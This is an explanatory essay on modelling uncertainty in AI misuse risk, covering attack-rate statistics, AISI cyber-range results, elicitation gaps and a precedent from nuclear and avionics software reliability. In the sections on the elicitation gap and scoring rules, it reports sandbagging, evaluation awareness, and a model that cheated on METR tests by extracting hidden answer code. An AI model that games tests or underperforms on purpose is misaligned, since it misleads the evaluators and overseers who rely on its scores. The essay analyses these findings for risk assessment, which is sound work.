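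The starting assumption also matters much more when events are rare. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, uses a = 0.5 and so favors low rates. It halves the average estimate after zero events, from 0.033 to 0.017 a year, but changes the estimate after 600 events by less than 0.1%.

Ransomware is close to the bottom row, because attacks are frequent enough for incident counts to narrow down the rate. Data can therefore help show whether AI has raised it. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* raises the possibility of requiring safeguards once AI is believed to increase cybercrime by 10%. If a country recorded 10,000 incidents a year at a steady rate, chance alone would typically move the count by about 1%, so a 10% rise would stand out. With 20 incidents a year, chance would typically move the count by 22%.

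Mass-casualty biological attacks are at the other end of the table. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has taken place and that experts still disagree about how much to worry. The absence of attacks is weak evidence because the record is so short. After three years with no events, the same calculation gives a 90% range that extends to one attack a year. Older records cover a longer period, but the attackers in them did not have today's AI models, so using those records changes the reference population.

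Counting more events does not help if many go unrecorded. Righetti cites one poison with about eight publicly recorded incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, which is more than 30 times the recorded rate. The ranges in the table cover only the rate of recorded events. An analyst who doesn't know what share of attempts gets recorded needs a separate, epistemic input for that share.

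### How the GovAI reports set their numbers

Righetti defines an attempt as at least a month's effort in a given year toward using an engineered virus as a weapon. A colleague searched past cases for people who might plausibly have pursued such an attack and found about two in 30 years among people with a science or engineering degree, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million such people a year. By the table's method, a count of two gives an eightfold range for the rate, not including uncertainty about which cases belong on the list.

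He compared this figure with figures for more common forms of violence, including plots to assassinate American presidents, and with a survey whose answers spanned several orders of magnitude. His central estimates are 0.3 attempts per million people a year for laboratory biologists with doctorates, 0.03 for people with science or engineering degrees, and 0.01 for everyone else. For each of the first two groups, the top of the 90% range is 100 times the bottom. Combined with his estimates of how many people could succeed, these rates give a 1% annual chance of an attack, with a range of 0.1% to 8%.

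One of Righetti's sources for success rates is a database of 581 attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 45% succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded, or 21%, with a range of roughly 13% to 32% from sampling error alone. Righetti adds that such databases probably miss failures more often than successes. If this one missed half the failures, the true success rate would be 10 of 86, or about 12%.

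A record that omits failed attempts makes attempts look too rare and the success rate too high. These errors cancel when an analyst multiplies the two numbers, but only if both come from the same record. For example, 20 attempts at a 1% success rate and 40 attempts at 0.5% both give 0.2 expected successes. A modeler who takes the number of attempts from expert judgment and the success rate from an incomplete database can easily overstate the risk.

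Halstead and Righetti instead divide the attackers in their worm model into five classes. For each class, they multiply the probability that it is capable of a major attack by the probability that at least one member would be willing to launch one that year. For simplicity, they assume that everyone in a class is equally capable. Whether a class is capable is therefore a single unknown fact, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic. The table gives their median estimates of willingness beside those of the specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) they surveyed.

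| Attacker class | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The agreement at the top comes largely from the size of the groups. Among around a million hobbyists, at least one would almost certainly be willing. But that probability barely reflects how many attackers there would be, since doubling the number of willing hobbyists would raise it only from 99% to 99.99%. The authors say that, in retrospect, a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

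There is little history to inform the lower rows, and the estimates diverge widely. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered this part of the survey. The smaller state-level teams launched no major worms from 1998 to 2009, from which the paper infers an upper bound of 8% a year, assuming such teams were capable at the time. That bound is too tight, because a Poisson process with a rate of one attack in 12 years would produce 12 quiet years 37% of the time. The rate would have to be about 25% a year for the chance of such a run to fall to 5%. The paper gives other reasons for its final range of 2% to 5%, including North Korea's greater success with targeted theft, and states low confidence in that range.

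The calculation combines the classes by multiplying the probabilities that each one does not attack and subtracting the result from one. This is correct if the classes act independently, but the 2017 leak gave attack tools to two classes at once, and a widely available AI model that could write such tools might give them to all five.

### An attempt rate needs two labels

The number of attempts next year is aleatory for an analyst who knows the rate. The rate itself is a frequency, but an analyst who has to estimate it also has epistemic uncertainty about its value. The rate may be constant, or it may drift as attackers and defenders adapt. Halstead and Righetti finished their survey in January 2026 and report that AI models' ability to write attack tools improved dramatically later that year, so even a perfect estimate of the earlier rate could soon have been out of date.

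Whether the rate stays constant or drifts can matter more than its average. Suppose the company's analyst no longer knows that there are 20 attempts a year, and instead thinks 5 and 35 are equally likely. The average is still 20, and 1% of attempts still succeed.

| What the analyst believes about attempts | At least one success in 1 year | At least one in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year, known | 18% | 86% |
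| 5 or 35 a year, the same every year | 17% | 68% |
| 5 or 35 a year, drawn afresh each year | 17% | 85% |

Over one year, the three descriptions give almost the same chance of avoiding harm. Over ten years, an unknown constant rate gives a much better chance of avoiding harm entirely, because a low rate would stay low. Drawing a new rate each year mixes good years with bad ones, so the result is close to that of the known average. Real attempt rates probably lie between the last two rows, since they change over time but years of frequent attacks often come in succession.

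An analyst should therefore record an attempt rate as a frequency in a stated population, give a range for it, and say how much it might change during the period modeled. The analyst should treat the success rate the same way, because a new technique or a better defense can change it for everyone at once.

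## Dangerous capability: a property or a success rate?

An attacker's chance of success can depend on what an AI model can do, and some risk models give that ability its own input. Murray and colleagues quote an earlier formula that multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. In this formula, an AI model either has the capability or lacks it, so the first probability is a credence. Murray and colleagues instead estimate the chance of success at each step of an attack, which is a frequency.

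Confusing the two can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose an analyst writes "30%" for a model's ability to break into a certain network. This could be a credence that the model succeeds every time, with the other 70% on its always failing. The chance of at least one break-in is then 30%, no matter how often an attacker runs the model. But if each try independently succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is:

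1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

As with the fair coin and the bent one, the two descriptions agree about a single try.

### Two meanings of "can"

"The model can do X" may describe a latent property, a lasting feature of the model that tests reveal only indirectly and imperfectly. Ability in algebra is a familiar example, since a headache on exam day lowers a pupil's mark but not the ability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems, estimating eight capabilities for each system and giving a standard deviation for each estimate. It also calculates how far the test data narrowed the initial uncertainty. A value of 1 means that the data removed all of that uncertainty, and 0 means that the estimate still rests entirely on the starting assumptions.

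The sentence may instead describe a success rate, which is defined only for a particular task, prompt, set of tools, computing budget and number of tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a model's probability of solving a task within a computing budget. If that probability is above a chosen threshold, the model can solve the task reliably. If it is close to zero, a correct answer is practically impossible. In between, the model may guess correctly by luck, which the definition does not count as capability.

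Both meanings cause problems when used alone. Someone who claims that a model has a latent capability, without stating the conditions under which it should appear, can blame every failure on the test. If capability is just a success rate, a better prompt gives the model a new ability even though nothing inside the model has changed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a middle position and defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. A single failed item is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, because the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer.

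### Reliable success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) draws on philosophical work about human abilities. In their account, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the prompt and the method for choosing the model's words. The model consists only of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers learned in training.

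An output counts as a "try" at X if aiming at X best explains it, and the term doesn't imply intention. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would also say 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it was not adding. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether a model is adding by changing the input. The output should change when the numbers change, and stay the same when only the phrasing does.

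This condition helps separate refusal from inability. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that such training usually reduces how often a model tries without removing the ability. A model that refuses nine requests in ten and succeeds at the tenth has a 10% success rate, but that figure mostly measures refusals. Their account works less well in a hypothetical case where no prompt could make the model try. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing this by requiring that some action the model is actually likely to take would lead to X.

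It is unclear whether a model that succeeds at a task three times in ten does it "reliably". Harding and Sharadin set no minimum success rate, and they note that the threshold depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, a single instance may be cause for concern. An attacker can also run the model again. If we count the number of tries among the background conditions, a model with a 30% success rate cannot reliably succeed in one try but can in ten. Repeated tries help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, which is easy for a break-in but much harder for a laboratory recipe that may have a hidden flaw.

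The latent property and the success rate then fit into one definition. If p(B) is the model's success rate under conditions B:

capability = the highest p(B) among all the conditions the analyst allows

For a trained model and a given task, only the outcome of a particular run is random. Each p(B), including the highest, is an unknown constant.

### Three successes in ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. According to The Decoder, the model starts without passwords and must get through about 20 machines to reach a protected database.

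In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. The model completed an average of 22 steps across the ten attempts, so even the failed runs look like real tries in Harding and Sharadin's sense.

Three successes in ten runs give an estimated success rate of 30%, but so few runs leave the rate very uncertain. The exact binomial 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, three or more successes in ten runs would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, three or fewer would be equally rare. An attacker's chance of at least one success in ten tries is 97% at a rate of 30%, but only 50% at the bottom of the interval and over 99.9% at the top.

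As with the unknown rate of misuse attempts, not knowing the success rate makes a long run of failures more likely. Suppose an analyst starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then sees 3 successes in 10 tries. The analyst would now expect a rate of one third on average, and would give a 5.5% chance that the next ten tries all fail. If the rate were known to be one third, that chance would be 1.7%.

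More runs would reduce this ignorance. With 30 successes in 100, the interval would shrink to between 21% and 40%. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise enough.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Harding and Sharadin count a model with changed parameters as a different model, so the May runs are not further evidence about the April success rate. Pooling them into 9 successes out of 20 would not give the success rate of either checkpoint.

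The doubling from three successes to six is weak evidence that the underlying success rate rose. If both checkpoints had the same rate and produced nine successes between them, chance alone would split those successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement. The April checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

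An analyst should therefore attribute uncertainty about whether a given April run succeeds to chance, and uncertainty about where April's success rate lies between 7% and 65% to ignorance. May's success rate is a separate unknown constant, because the model had changed.

The 97% figure also depends on the simulation. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, a failed first attempt might alert the staff and so change the conditions for the second. If someone attacked ten different companies instead, the model might succeed easily against three of them and have no chance against the other seven.

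### Why an average misleads about repeated tries

AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. That figure averages results over many tasks, with five runs of each, and we cannot infer from it how often the model would succeed given several tries at the same task.

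The table shows three ways of producing the same average. The division between tasks is invented.

| Success rates behind an average of 73% | One try at each task | Five tries at each task |
|---|---|---|
| 73% on every task | 73% | 99.9% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 46% on the other half | 73% | 98% |
| 100% on 73% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 73% | 73% |

If every task is equally hard, repetition solves nearly all of them. If some tasks are beyond the model, repetition does nothing for those. An analyst who puts the average into the formula for repeated tries will therefore overstate the share of tasks solved, unless the tasks are equally hard. For k tries, where pᵢ is the success rate on task i:

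average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − average of pᵢ)ᵏ

AISI's results for GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, show that failures can be concentrated in a single task. Six tasks in one of AISI's test suites would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes), GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. All its failures were on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved that task on every attempt too, which no analyst could have predicted from the average success rate.

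### The elicitation gap

Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between that best performance and what a test recorded. A success shows that the model can do the task under at least one set of conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more computing. A test alone therefore gives a lower bound on capability, apart from sampling error. In April, AISI accordingly concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

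The evidence suggests that the gap can be large and that it varies between models. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit in its task suite so that it can compare models over time. It says that this limit and its simple scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, lead it to understate what models can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task must be before they start to fail. In The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, also got further with more tokens, but AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately. A correction based on 2025 models would therefore probably be too small for newer ones.

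AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in a harder simulation, these two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped such a run after about 3% of the tokens it needed. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and expects that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them.

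"Every completed run" is also less informative without the number of runs. Three successes in three runs would be compatible with a success rate as low as 29%, whereas ten in ten would make a rate below 69% unlikely.

The lower bound applies to the task that AISI set, and real networks may be harder. The simulated company had no security staff, and AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, as AISI had intended them to do. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. A model could therefore exceed its score with better elicitation and still fall short of it against a well-defended company. An analyst needs separate inputs for the elicitation gap and for the difference between the test and the real target, because the second can raise or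 lower the estimate.

A model might also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation. That awareness would make sandbagging possible, but it is not evidence that the model did it. The misbehavior METR caught during the tests was cheating, which raises scores. METR worries more that future models could learn to hide undesirable behavior, which would make a cleaner record less reassuring. It thinks outsiders could not rule this out with ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's systems.

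Repeating a test does not close the elicitation gap. If a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance holds a model at 30% when it could reach 80%, a thousand runs will give a very precise estimate of 30%. The shortfall is fixed for that model and test, so uncertainty about it is epistemic.

Every input that rests on the same test shares this shortfall. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a test puts the model's success rate at 40% for each. The analyst has a 50% credence that the test brought out the model's best, and a 50% credence that the true figure is 80% at every step. The chance that the model completes the attack is:

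0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 29%

If the analyst draws the shortfall separately for each step, each step's chance of success averages 60%, and the overall chance comes out at 0.6³, or about 22%. Separate draws also make the result look more certain than it is. The true chance is either 6% or 51%, and the analyst doesn't know which. This matters in practice because Murray and colleagues estimate several factors in their cyber models from the same benchmark scores.

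### When the scoring rule outweighs the sample

METR summarizes a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

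METR had to decide how to score those runs, and it published the result of each choice.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Under the standard rule, the interval from sampling error runs from 5 to 40 hours, a factor of eight. Changing the rule raises the estimate about 24-fold, to almost seven times the top of that interval. More runs would narrow the interval under any given rule, but would not help METR choose between rules.

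The right rule depends on the question. A model should not get credit for finding the answer key if the question is how much legitimate programming work it can do, but stealing hidden code might count as a relevant skill if the concern is hacking. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would discard the cheating runs, because an attempt to solve the assigned task is not the best explanation for them. They warn, however, that conclusions become weaker when few genuine tries remain. This happened to METR, which was left with no data on several long tasks and an interval whose upper bound is almost 900 times its lower bound.

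METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result depends on elicitation as well as scoring. An analyst who copies "11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40" into a risk model records the sampling error but omits the larger uncertainty.

### Thresholds, sharp and vague

AI companies often tie their safety measures to capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for AI that improves itself. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached that level, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

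Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a settled fact once someone has specified the threshold, the elicitation standard and the model. For example, the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview, with AISI's scaffold and 100 million tokens, either finishes The Last Ones in more than half of its runs or does not, and further runs would help show which. The table gives the credence an analyst should have in three such claims after seeing AISI's results, if they initially treated all success rates as equally likely.

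| Claim about the success rate on The Last Ones | April checkpoint (3 of 10) | May checkpoint (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Above 50% | 11% | 73% |
| Above 90% | Under 0.001% | 0.3% |

These figures apply to the model as AISI tested it. If the threshold refers to the best performance anyone could get from the model, the analyst must also allow for the elicitation gap, and every credence for a rate below 100% should be higher.

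Many thresholds are less precise. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the December results do not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The warning is sensible, but its wording could not serve as a threshold until someone specified what success rate counts as "reliably" and what counts as "hardened". Murray and colleagues likewise object to risk assessments that rely on words such as "significantly", because such predictions are hard to prove wrong.

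Suppose a rule applies to models that can "reliably" finish The Last Ones, without defining the word. If "reliably" means more than 10% of the time, the analyst's credence that the April checkpoint qualifies is 98%. If it means more than half the time, the credence is 11%. Averaging the two gives about 55%, which is not a credence in either claim. More data would not help, because if the true rate is 30%, unlimited testing would raise the first credence to 100% and lower the second to zero, leaving their average at 50%.

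This remaining doubt is ambiguity, which is neither chance nor ignorance. Someone has to decide what the rule means, and until then the analyst should report a separate credence for each plausible meaning. But if whoever wrote the rule had a definite number in mind and didn't write it down, the doubt is ignorance, and asking them would settle it.

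## A precedent: does a program contain a fault?

Engineers who assess safety software faced a similar mixture of fixed facts and chance decades before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. A conventional program is deterministic (the same inputs and stored data always produce the same result), and it doesn't wear out as a pump or a valve does. Yet regulators want to know how likely the software in an aircraft or a nuclear reactor is to fail, and it isn't obvious what that probability could mean.

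The usual answer is that the fault is fixed and its trigger is random. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains that a faulty program is certain to fail whenever circumstances activate the fault, but that those circumstances occur with some probability. Suppose a reactor's shutdown program mishandles any temperature reading between 341 and 342 degrees. Nothing in the program is random, but if one emergency in a thousand produces a reading in that range, the program fails in one emergency in a thousand. That rate depends on both the program and its surroundings, so it could change if the operators ran the reactor hotter.

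Real faults differ greatly in how easily they are triggered. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) gives two examples from spaceflight. The Space Shuttle's first software had a fault that caused a synchronization error in more than 1% of start-ups. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had one that was certain to cause the loss of the mission.

### Does software fail at random?

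Not all engineers accepted this answer. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) records their disagreement. Some said that software does not "fail", because nothing in it physically changes when it gives a wrong result. Others said that a program either works or doesn't, so its reliability must be zero or one. Still others accepted that software fails but denied that anyone could model the failures with probabilities.

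The zero-or-one view is correct about whether a program contains a fault, since that is settled once the programmers have finished. But a plant operator also needs to know how often the fault will make the program fail. The shutdown program in the example definitely contains a fault, yet the program still works in 999 emergencies out of 1,000.

The National Research Council committee approached the dispute as a practical problem. Analysts who model the risk of a whole plant have to make some assumption about its software. Many left it out, which amounts to assuming that it never fails. They could instead assume that it always fails and design the plant to survive that, or they could abandon probabilistic analysis, which the committee thought impractical. The committee agreed that analysts may use a software failure probability to judge how much digital systems contribute to a plant's overall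 risk, and it preferred this to ignoring software failures.

It also concluded that these probabilities do not differ substantially from those for many other rare events, and that analysts could set bounds on them with random tests and expert judgment. One member, Nancy Leveson, disagreed with that conclusion.

Nuclear engineers still lack the records to estimate such probabilities routinely. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched 1,580 reports of safety-significant events at U.S. plants from 2016 to 2023. They found 43 that involved digital systems, 20 of them related to software. The records do not consistently show how many such devices the plants had, how long they ran or how often they had to act, so the 20 software-related events cannot be converted into a failure frequency.

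### Failing rarely or never

Bertolino and Strigini describe two approaches to assessing critical software. Supporters of the "statistical" approach run the program under realistic conditions and estimate how often it fails. Supporters of the "perfectionist" approach use inspections and mathematical proofs to build confidence that it contains no faults. The statistical approach yields a frequency and the perfectionist approach a credence, and both affect the chance that a system gets through its working life without failing:

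P(no failure in T demands) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − θ)ᵀ

A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The credence that the program is free of faults is c, and a faulty program fails on a share θ of demands. The probability of failure on a single demand is therefore (1 − c) × θ. The 2% chance of a misalignment incident in the invented company's first month had the same form.

The two kinds of evidence have very different value over a long life. The table compares a program known to fail on one demand in 10 million with one that an assessor is 90% confident has no faults, using Bertolino and Strigini's illustrative lifetimes.

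| System | Demands in a lifetime | No failure, if it fails on 1 demand in 10 million | No failure, if 90% likely to be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear shutdown system | 60 | 99.9994% | At least 90% |
| Flight-critical system in one type of airliner | 3.6 million | 70% | At least 90% |
| Critical system in one model of car | 3 billion | Practically zero | At least 90% |

A low failure rate is enough for a shutdown system that rarely has to act. For the airliner and the car, a moderate credence that the program has no faults is worth more than a very low failure rate.

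Testing alone also cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates. Rushby puts the practical limit at about one failure in 10,000. Aircraft makers aim for about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for each critical function, and he cites a calculation that testing for that rate could take 114,000 years.

### One complex channel and one simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine a failure rate with a credence. The idea grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor by itself. The primary system had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. It ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might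 have claimed that its design had no faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. They describe each channel with a different kind of number:

- **Probability of failure on demand**, or pA, is the share of demands on which channel A fails, if demands arise as they would in real operation. It is a frequency, and its reference population is the set of demands.
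- **Possible perfection** describes channel B. A channel is perfect if it will never fail in its operating environment, however long it runs. Assessors cannot be certain of this, so they give a probability, pB, that the channel is imperfect.

"Perfect" here means only that the program never fails critically. Channel B would still count as perfect if it displayed a misspelled label but always shut down the reactor when necessary. Littlewood and Rushby also leave out hardware breakdowns, which they consider better understood.

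Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments showing that programs written by separate teams cannot be assumed to fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, and the hard ones tend to cause both programs to fail. We therefore cannot simply multiply the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand. If each channel failed on one demand in 1,000, both could fail together on more than one in a million.

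Suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each program fails on one hard demand in ten, independently of the other, and never fails on an easy one. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. The chance that both fail on the same demand is:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The chance that both channels fail is then one in 10,000, a hundred times the product of their failure rates. In general, this chance equals the product plus a covariance, which measures how far the two channels tend to fail on the same demands. Assessors usually don't know the covariance and have no easy way to estimate it.

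Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether channel B is imperfect, instead of how often it fails. That leaves four possible cases on any demand.

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A handles the demand | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | Counted as a system failure |

The last case need not be a disaster, because an imperfect channel B might still work on that particular demand. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect channel B fails whenever channel A does. The probability that the system fails is then no more than the probability of that one case:

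P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= pA × pB

The last line requires that channel A be no more likely to fail on a given demand if channel B is imperfect. This is reasonable when pA is known, because a fault in channel B is there every day, so we learn nothing about today's demand by learning that the fault exists. If we learned instead that channel B had failed today, we would suspect that today's demand was hard and that channel A was more likely to fail too. Hard demands can still cause both channels to fail, but the worst-case assumption already allows for that.

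However, the bound may be far too pessimistic. A channel B with one obscure fault might catch nearly all of channel A's failures, but the bound is calculated as if it caught none.

### When the two numbers are uncertain

So far the assessors have known pA and pB exactly. In practice they have to estimate both, and what they learn about one channel can change what they believe about the other. For example, if channel A fails in testing, they may also doubt channel B, because the developers may have misunderstood what the whole system was supposed to do.

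Suppose an assessor has a 90% credence that the developers understood the requirements, in which case both numbers are practically zero. The other 10% is on a misunderstanding, which would make pA 1% and pB 10%. The averages are 0.1% for pA and 1% for pB, and multiplying them gives one failure in 100,000 demands. But both numbers are high in the same circumstances, so the correct bound is:

0.10 × 1% × 10% = 0.01%

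That is one in 10,000, ten times as high, because the assessor's beliefs reintroduce the dependence that Littlewood and Rushby removed from the demands.

To deal with it exactly, an assessor would have to give a credence for every combination of pA and pB, which few people could do. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for linking the two beliefs is a common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared part. They therefore ask the assessor for a credence, C, that some such cause exists. If it does, they assume that channel A fails on every demand and that channel B is imperfect. The bound becomes:

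P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Here PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of the two numbers if there is no common cause. In their worked example, Littlewood and Rushby set C at 1 in 100,000, which matches a recommended limit on claims about common causes in British nuclear plants. They set PA at 1 in 1,000 and PB at 1 in 100:

0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002

The whole system therefore fails on at most about one demand in 50,000 (0.00002), compared with one in 1,000 for channel A alone. Half of that bound comes from C. If better evidence reduced PB tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the bound would fall only to 0.000011, and no improvement in either channel could bring it below C.

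The result is only as trustworthy as C. The assessor who worried about misunderstood requirements had the same average estimates for the two channels, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but a correct bound of 1 in 10,000. Setting C at 1 in 100,000 would make the calculated bound five times too low, and C would have to be about nine times as large to correct it. Littlewood and Rushby state that C must capture all the dependence, but an assessor cannot use the formula to check whether it does.

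They also describe a rule that does not need C, which they summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 15%, however closely the two are linked. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. But the rule does not limit the failure probability in the remaining 15% of cases. If the system failed on 1% of demands in those cases, the average failure probability would be about 1 in 670.

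### Two meanings of "probability of perfection"

Littlewood and Rushby imagine all the programs that the same development process could have produced for the same task. They treat channel B as a random draw from this population, so pB is the share of these programs that are imperfect. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), separates this share from an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect.

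The share of a process's programs that are imperfect and an assessor's credence that a particular program is imperfect can start out equal and then diverge. Suppose 1% of the programs from a certain process are imperfect. Before examining a new one, an assessor should have a 1% credence that it is imperfect. If a test then exposes a fault, that credence rises to 100%, but the share of imperfect programs from the process is still 1%. Long operation without failure would lower the credence.

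The share is also a constant that an assessor can be unsure about, so it makes sense to be 90% confident that fewer than one program in 10,000 is imperfect. But Zhao argues that it makes no sense to speak of confidence in one's confidence about a single program, which is either perfect or not.

Littlewood and Rushby classify uncertainty about channel B's perfection as aleatory because they picture a random draw from a population of programs. Once the program exists, the draw has already happened and the uncertainty is epistemic. Zhao shows that the bound does not depend on imagining a population. He replaces pB with 1 if this program is imperfect and 0 if it is perfect, so the system's failure probability is at most pA in the first case and zero in the second.

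Zhao also shows how little an assessor can conclude without knowing how the two doubts are linked. If an assessor is 99% confident that channel B is perfect and 95% confident that channel A fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, the bound on the system's failure probability is still about 1%. The bound is that high because the assessor has not ruled out that channel A fails on every demand if channel B is imperfect.

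The bound improves a thousandfold, to about 1 in 100,000, if the assessor is also certain that channel A never fails on more than one demand in 1,000. Zhao concedes that a much simpler argument gives almost the same answer. There is a 1% chance that channel B is imperfect, and even then the system fails on at most 0.1% of demands, so the overall probability of failure is at most 1% × 0.1%.

The two meanings call for different evidence. An assessor can learn about the population from the record of earlier programs made in the same way, and about a particular program by testing it or checking a proof. Zhao suggests that policymakers, who set rules for many systems, will usually want the share, while a regulator deciding whether to license one system will want the credence. He also proposes using the average estimate of the share as a starting credence for a new program. For AI, this would require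 treating training runs as a population.

### Simple software in a known environment

Very few programs can plausibly be called free of faults. Bertolino and Strigini think an assessor could reasonably be more than 90% confident that a program has no faults if it has a few lines of code, only compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and has been checked with great care. They consider the chance that a popular word processor has no faults negligible. For a larger program, one can still plausibly claim that one particular kind of failure cannot happen, if a proof rules it out.

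Even for simple programs, there is little data for estimating the probability of a fault. Bertolino and Strigini point out that hardly anyone collects statistics on how often well-checked programs turn out to be faulty. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing them.

A proof cannot establish perfection by itself, because it shows only that the program matches its specification. Rushby believes that mistaken requirements are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The aircraft's monitoring software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the software triggered a reset, as its designers had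 specified, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

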